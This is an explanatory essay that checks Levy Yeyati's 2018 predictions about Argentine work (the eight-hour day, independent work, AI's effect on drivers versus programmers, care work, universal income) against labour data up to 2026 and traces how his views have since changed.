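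Finland's experiment paid 2,000 unemployed people about €560 a month in 2017 and 2018. According to the Universidad Nacional de San Martín bulletin, it improved their well-being but not their job prospects. Since everyone in it was unemployed, it could not show whether people with jobs would work less. A later American trial is more informative on that point. El Cronista reports that people who received $1,000 a month worked 1.3 to 1.4 hours a week less than the control group, or around 3% of a 40-hour week. Eva Vivalt, one of the lead researchers, called the reduction moderate. Both payments were temporary, and the recipients did not have to finance them. A permanent national scheme would need taxes, which also affect willingness to work.

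One argument for a universal income in Argentina is that it removes a good reason to work off the books. A person can lose other benefits by taking a registered job, but a universal income continues whatever the person does.

The cost is simple to calculate. If everyone receives 10% of GDP per head, the population cancels out:

(10% × GDP ÷ population) × population = 10% of GDP

A universal payment costs less when it replaces existing transfers, but the savings are often smaller than supporters hope. In a hypothetical country of 100 people with a GDP of 10,000 pesos, paying everyone 10 pesos would cost 1,000. If 20 of them are pensioners who already receive 40 pesos each, abolishing their pensions would save 800 and leave a net cost of 200, but each pensioner would go from 40 pesos to 10. To avoid leaving any pensioner worse off, the government could cut each pension by at most 10 pesos.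 That would save 200 and leave a net cost of 800 pesos, or 8% of GDP.

Informality makes the financing harder. A 10% tax on all income would cover the full 1,000 pesos. If half of all income were off the books, the rate on the other half would have to be 20%, which would give people another reason to hide what they earn. The IMF (2018) lists similar trade-offs, including payments to richer households, weaker incentives to work and competing uses for scarce revenue. It also discusses whether the state can collect the taxes fairly and run a complex programme of payments.

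In 2020, during the pandemic, the government introduced the Ingreso Familiar de Emergencia (IFE), an emergency payment to households that had lost income, many of which depended on informal work. This brought Argentina closer to the idea than any pilot had. Levy Yeyati told Apertura that the payment would be politically difficult to withdraw. He wanted to coordinate it with existing benefits, such as the universal child allowance, in a universal income floor that would cover everyone without accidentally paying anyone twice. A floor can cost much less than an equal payment to everyone if it only tops up low incomes, but the state then has to know what people earn, which is difficult when so many are paid in cash.

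Levy Yeyati was wrong about the politics. The government stopped the IFE after three payments, all for 2020, and Argentina had not adopted a universal income by late 2026. Milei's second reform addresses one small part of the problem by letting people on social assistance who take a registered job keep their benefits for up to a year, if they still meet the other conditions.

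## Which of its expectations have held up?

Levy Yeyati's proposals follow from how he expected work to change. The book's chapter on the future looks 20 years ahead, to about 2038, so less than half of that period has passed. Argentine work has already changed in some of the ways he expected, but often for reasons that have little to do with technology.

| Expectation | Has it happened? | Is technology the cause? |
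|---|---|---|
| The eight-hour day dies out | Not borne out so far | Where hours have fallen, a lack of work is the likelier cause |
| Independent work grows | Borne out | Mostly not; a stagnant economy explains it better |
| The kind of work changes more than the amount | Borne out for contracts, not for skills | Little sign of it |
| AI affects drivers and couriers more than doctors, accountants and programmers | Not borne out | AI reached office and software work first; too early to judge its effect on Argentine jobs |
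| Care, social skills and handmade work hold out | Too early | Care is still hard to automate |

### The eight-hour day

At the book's presentation in May 2018, Levy Yeyati said the eight-hour day was "heading towards extinction" in Argentina and worldwide, according to Wakeman. He expected new sources of income that would not require such a fixed routine.

Long hours were still common at the end of 2025. INDEC's *Mercado de trabajo. Tasas e indicadores socioeconómicos (EPH)* (2026), based on the national statistics institute's household survey, reports that 29.2% of employed people worked more than 45 hours a week. Another 12.3% worked fewer than 35 hours and wanted more. The 29.2% includes people who work eight hours a day, six days a week, so a long week does not necessarily mean that the eight-hour day has disappeared.

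These figures measure hours worked but not how those hours are scheduled. A courier who rides for ten hours a day in three separate stretches has lost the fixed routine Levy Yeyati was talking about, but the survey doesn't distinguish her from a shop assistant with a long day. Some of the change he expected could be happening without showing up in the data.

Earnings data suggest that working hours have, if anything, become longer. Using a household survey by the Universidad Católica Argentina, *Escenario laboral 2010-2025* (Donza, 2026) finds that the purchasing power of average hourly earnings fell by 31.2% between 2010 and 2025, while that of monthly earnings fell by only 20.6%. The simplest explanation is that people worked more hours to make up for lower pay, though a change in the mix of workers could have a similar effect.

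Hours do seem to have fallen for some people in 2025. Agustín Salvia, who coordinated Donza's report, commented on the second-quarter figures in La Nación's *El desempleo se mantuvo estable y cerró el segundo trimestre en 7,6%* (2025). He thought that employees and the self-employed had probably both had less work and were looking for extra hours that they could not find. Levy Yeyati had told his audience in 2018 that losing work need not mean losing income, but these people lost income along with their hours.

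### Independent work

Levy Yeyati predicted in Americas Quarterly that artificial intelligence would shift job creation towards independent and often precarious work. Independent work has grown a good deal since then. CIPPEC's *IA y el futuro del mercado laboral* (2026) reports that, over the ten years it covers, registered private employment fell by 0.9% while the number of people registered as self-employed, in the monotributo or the general regime, rose by 27%.

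The trend continued under Milei. CEPA (2026), an economic think tank, counts 200,941 registered private jobs lost between November 2023 and December 2025, and 159,501 more people in the monotributo. Some of these additional monotributo workers may be disguised employees doing the same work for the same firm as before.

The household survey, which also covers unregistered workers, shows the same trend. Own-account workers made up about 20.5% of employed people in 2016–17 and about 25% at the end of 2025, while the share of wage earners fell from 75% to 71.5%. The comparison is rough because the later figures include people over 64.

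The prediction was fairly safe because the shift toward independent work had already begun. Levy Yeyati and Montané found that when job creation picked up in December 2015, independent work drove it while formal private employment kept shrinking. They warned in 2019 that living conditions would worsen if jobs continued to grow this way without a structural reform for the self-employed.

A stagnant economy is a better explanation for the shift than technology. CIFRA (2026), a research centre linked to the CTA union confederation, calculates that economic activity in mid-2026 was only 1% higher than in the last quarter of 2017. The population grew over that period, and firms that were not expanding had little reason to hire. Donza argues that in a crisis people take refuge in what he calls the micro-informal sector (non-professional self-employment and very small, unproductive businesses) rather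 than stay unemployed. That sector grew from 53.2% to 55.8% of employment between 2023 and 2025, almost entirely because more people were self-employed. The share of those self-employed people with no pension contributions rose from 78.9% to 85.5%.

If machines had been replacing employees on a large scale, output per worker would have risen. Instead, formal private employment and total output both hardly moved while the number of independent workers grew, so output per worker probably fell. This is evidence against rapid automation, although the averages could hide automation in a few industries, since some did much better than others.

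Technology may have influenced which independent jobs people took, though apps did not create the shortage of salaried jobs. Someone who loses a salaried job can start driving for an app more easily than they can open a shop.

Informality has also increased, although by how much depends on the definition. In late 2025, 36.3% of wage earners had no pension contribution deducted from their pay, compared with about a third in 2016–17. CIPPEC's average of almost 35% for the past decade is probably based on a similar definition. INDEC also publishes a broader rate that includes independent workers, which reached 45% in the second quarter of 2026, up from 43.2% a year earlier, according to iProfesional's *El desempleo subió al 7,9% y afectó a 1,7 millones de argentinos* (2026). CNN Chile's *El desempleo en Argentina subió al 7,9 % en el segundo trimestre* (2026) calls this a record, but the series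 began only at the end of 2023, according to El Día Online's *El desempleo se mantuvo y creció la informalidad durante el primer trimestre* (2026).

### How much work, and what kind

According to Colabello's summary, the book's annex focuses more on what kinds of work will remain than on how much, but elsewhere in the book Levy Yeyati leans towards the sceptics on both jobs and wages.

So far, employment has not fallen. In the second quarter of 2026 unemployment was 7.9% and 45% of the whole population had a job, according to Punto Biz's *El desempleo avanzó 0,1 puntos en el segundo trimestre* (2026). Unemployment had been 8.5% in 2016, two years before the book. Wages fell, mainly between 2017 and 2023, and Donza links the decline to inflation, devaluation and the exhaustion of successive economic programmes. Levy Yeyati was therefore right to be pessimistic about pay, but he was wrong about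 the cause.

A steady unemployment rate is a poor guide to the quality of jobs. By the Universidad Católica's count, only 38.8% of economically active adults had a job with full labour rights in 2025. Another 27% had regular but precarious work, and 24.1% were in odd jobs, temporary or unpaid work, or employment programmes.

Contracts and protection changed, but the mix of skills changed little. At the end of 2025, professional and technical jobs made up about 28% of employment, intermediate "operative" jobs 56% and unskilled jobs 16%. The 2016–17 map, which used slightly different categories, had 24% in high-skilled jobs and 14% in low-skilled ones. Job polarisation would have shrunk the middle considerably, but it still accounts for more than half of all jobs. Argentines are doing broadly the same kinds of work as before, with less protection. If technology explained that loss of protection,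 the tasks should have changed as well.

Unemployment among people aged 14 to 29 rose by more than three percentage points over 2025, to around 16% or 17%, but was stable among those aged 30 to 64. CIPPEC cites a study by the AI company Anthropic in which firms had slowed their hiring of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations where people use AI most. The study is about the United States, so it cannot show that AI caused the Argentine increase, and when firms stop hiring for any reason, newcomers are hurt first. Youth unemployment in Argentina also varies a lot from quarter to quarter. Among young women, it was 19.2% at the start of 2025 and 12.7% two quarters later.

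### Drivers and programmers

Levy Yeyati wrote in Americas Quarterly that he expected artificial intelligence to affect drivers and couriers more than doctors, accountants and programmers. He was right that it would reach both ends of the labour market, but wrong about which end it would affect more.

Researchers now usually measure a job's exposure to AI, meaning the share of its tasks that AI could perform or speed up. CIPPEC, drawing on the Anthropic study, reports high exposure in administrative and office work and low exposure in manual work, care and jobs that must be done in person. By late 2026, AI agents could write, test and correct software with little help, including tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. Argentine passengers and restaurants still depend on human drivers and couriers. Congress gave these workers their own legal regime in 2026, which suggests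 that it didn't expect their jobs to disappear soon.

The mistake came from the reasonable assumption that machines can only do tasks that someone can write down as instructions. On that assumption, software that diagnoses illnesses or writes other software should be harder to build than software that follows a road. Language models learn from huge amounts of text and code, so nobody has to write the instructions. There is no similar store of examples for a physical task like carrying a parcel up a dark staircase.

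Cost also matters. The McKinsey Global Institute points out that work in Latin America is more physical than in the United States and Europe, and that automating physical work often requires robots, which can cost more to deploy than software. Lower wages also give firms less reason to automate. To take some invented numbers, if a self-driving van costs US$30,000 a year more to run than an ordinary one, a firm that pays its driver US$50,000 would save money by buying it, but a firm that pays US$10,000 would lose money. An AI coding tool that costs US$2,400 a year and saves a quarter of a programmer's time would pay for itself even if the programmer earned only US$20,000. With these numbers, an Argentine firm would automate part of the programmer's job long before the driver's.

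In *Estructura productiva, exposición a la IA y resiliencia laboral*, a working paper from the Universidad del CEMA in Buenos Aires, Cafferata (2026) compares Argentina with the United States. He concludes that economies that depend less on easily codified cognitive tasks, and more on energy, minerals, food and construction, could keep more of their jobs while AI is spreading. The claim is conditional and covers only the early and middle stages of that spread. It also offers little reassurance about Argentines who work in offices, and the Government of Argentina counts more than half of formal private jobs as highly exposed to generative AI. If AI displaces many of these workers, Argentina will lose registered jobs, which it already has too few of.

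Gustavo Béliz came closer on software when he warned in 2018 that artificial intelligence could replace Argentina's "already limited coders". Wakeman adds that this threatened the training of future generations. Béliz's warning has proved right about what AI can do. AI's effect on programmers' jobs in Argentina is less clear, because INDEC's quarterly figures do not separate programmers from other professionals and technicians. A country with few programmers might also gain from tools that let each of them do more.

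By 2024, students had not been put off computing. CIPPEC reports that it was the fastest-growing field of study at Argentine universities between 2014 and 2024, growing by 53%, although it was still small. Economics and administration grew by 1% and remained the largest field in the public system. This worries CIPPEC because the field leads to the kind of office work where exposure is high. The figures end before AI agents could do whole programming tasks well, so Béliz's concern about training may still prove justified.

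### Care and handmade work

Levy Yeyati expected social intelligence and creativity to protect jobs, and he still held that view in a 2024 interview in La Voz de San Justo, *El fin del trabajo, tal como lo conocemos, es posible y probable*. He lists teaching, therapy and the care of children, adults and sick people as work that should last. He also predicts that buyers will ask for a "certificate of humanity", much as they now ask for proof that a painting is authentic, and will pay extra for it.

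The exposure studies support his expectations about care work, but there is no sign yet of a boom in it. Teaching, health and social services, and domestic service together employed about 21% of working Argentines at the end of both 2024 and 2025. Domestic service, which includes much paid care at home as well as cleaning, has shrunk from more than 8% of employment in the 2016–17 map to about 7%, more likely because households have less money to spend than because of automation.

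Jobs that are safe from automation can still be bad jobs. Most domestic workers, for example, are employed informally. Levy Yeyati's own account of displaced workers also gives reason to doubt that care work would be a refuge, because office workers who lose their jobs and move into care would push down pay there too.

Much care is unpaid. Donza reports that the share of adults who do intensive unpaid domestic work rose from 56.5% in 2010 to 66.2% in 2024. The 2024 share was 82.6% among women and 47.7% among men. In the interview, Levy Yeyati asks whether women dominate caring occupations because they are better prepared for them or because of a cultural pattern that could change once men lose their jobs. He and his co-author do not answer the question.

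His prediction about handmade work is harder to test. AI can already produce images, songs and videos, so the prediction now depends entirely on what buyers will prefer. He may be right that people will pay more for a human performer or a handmade table. But originals are expensive partly because they are rare, and a market for rare things cannot employ many people.

### What Levy Yeyati has revised

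*Automatizados*, which Levy Yeyati wrote in 2024 with Darío Judzik, a labour economist at Di Tella's School of Government, drops the earlier ranking of occupations. Levy Yeyati said in an interview that automation was replacing sophisticated intellectual skills as well as routine tasks. He now thinks that a software developer will fare better than a programmer, because the developer mediates between the technology and its users. This is a narrower category than "high-skilled work", and it moves him closer to Béliz's position.

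Levy Yeyati has also become less worried about Latin America, which in 2018 he considered more exposed to technological unemployment than rich countries. *Why AI May Be Better for Latin America Than You Think* says the old consensus about vanishing mid-level jobs seemed clear "a few years ago". It adds that an IMF report contributes to a sense that the region, though poorly prepared, may lose less than people had thought. He does not treat low exposure as good news in itself. In the 2024 interview he said that AI could make Argentina poorer if richer economies adopted it and Argentina did not.

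His view of inequality has changed too. In the Americas Quarterly article, he expected technology to widen the pay gap between skilled and unskilled workers. In his 2026 interview with El Cronista, he said that in firms that adopt AI, productivity rises much more for people in the lowest positions than for managers, so AI evens things out, "perhaps downwards". This evidence doesn't cover people outside those firms, such as street vendors, and he added that more than half of informal or independent workers lack the skills the market demands. AI could therefore narrow the gap between a clerk and her manager while widening the gap between both and a street vendor.

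He has become more definite about how much work there will be. One of the four hypotheses in *Automatizados* is that history will not repeat itself and there will be less work. Another is that work will become unpaid rather than vanish. He and Judzik call the end of work as we know it "possible and probable", and think it could be liberating under the right conditions. Two years later he told El Cronista that he was not apocalyptic, and that people would have different tasks and fewer hours. The Argentine data do not yet show a general fall in hours, so this is still a forecast. He is wary of forecasts himself, and in his La Nación column *La profecía que se devora a sí misma* (2026) he argues against people who promise that AI's computing power will make the future perfectly predictable.

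His complaint about training has hardly changed since 2019. He told El Cronista that Argentina was discussing labour reforms but nobody had talked specifically about training. That is slightly unfair to the 2026 labour reform, which includes a basic training programme. He also complained that governments were avoiding the question of how people would get an income if they worked fewer paid hours, and had left it to technology billionaires such as Elon Musk and Sam Altman. He suggested more public goods, or transfers with some conditions, and said countries had about ten years to deal with the problem.
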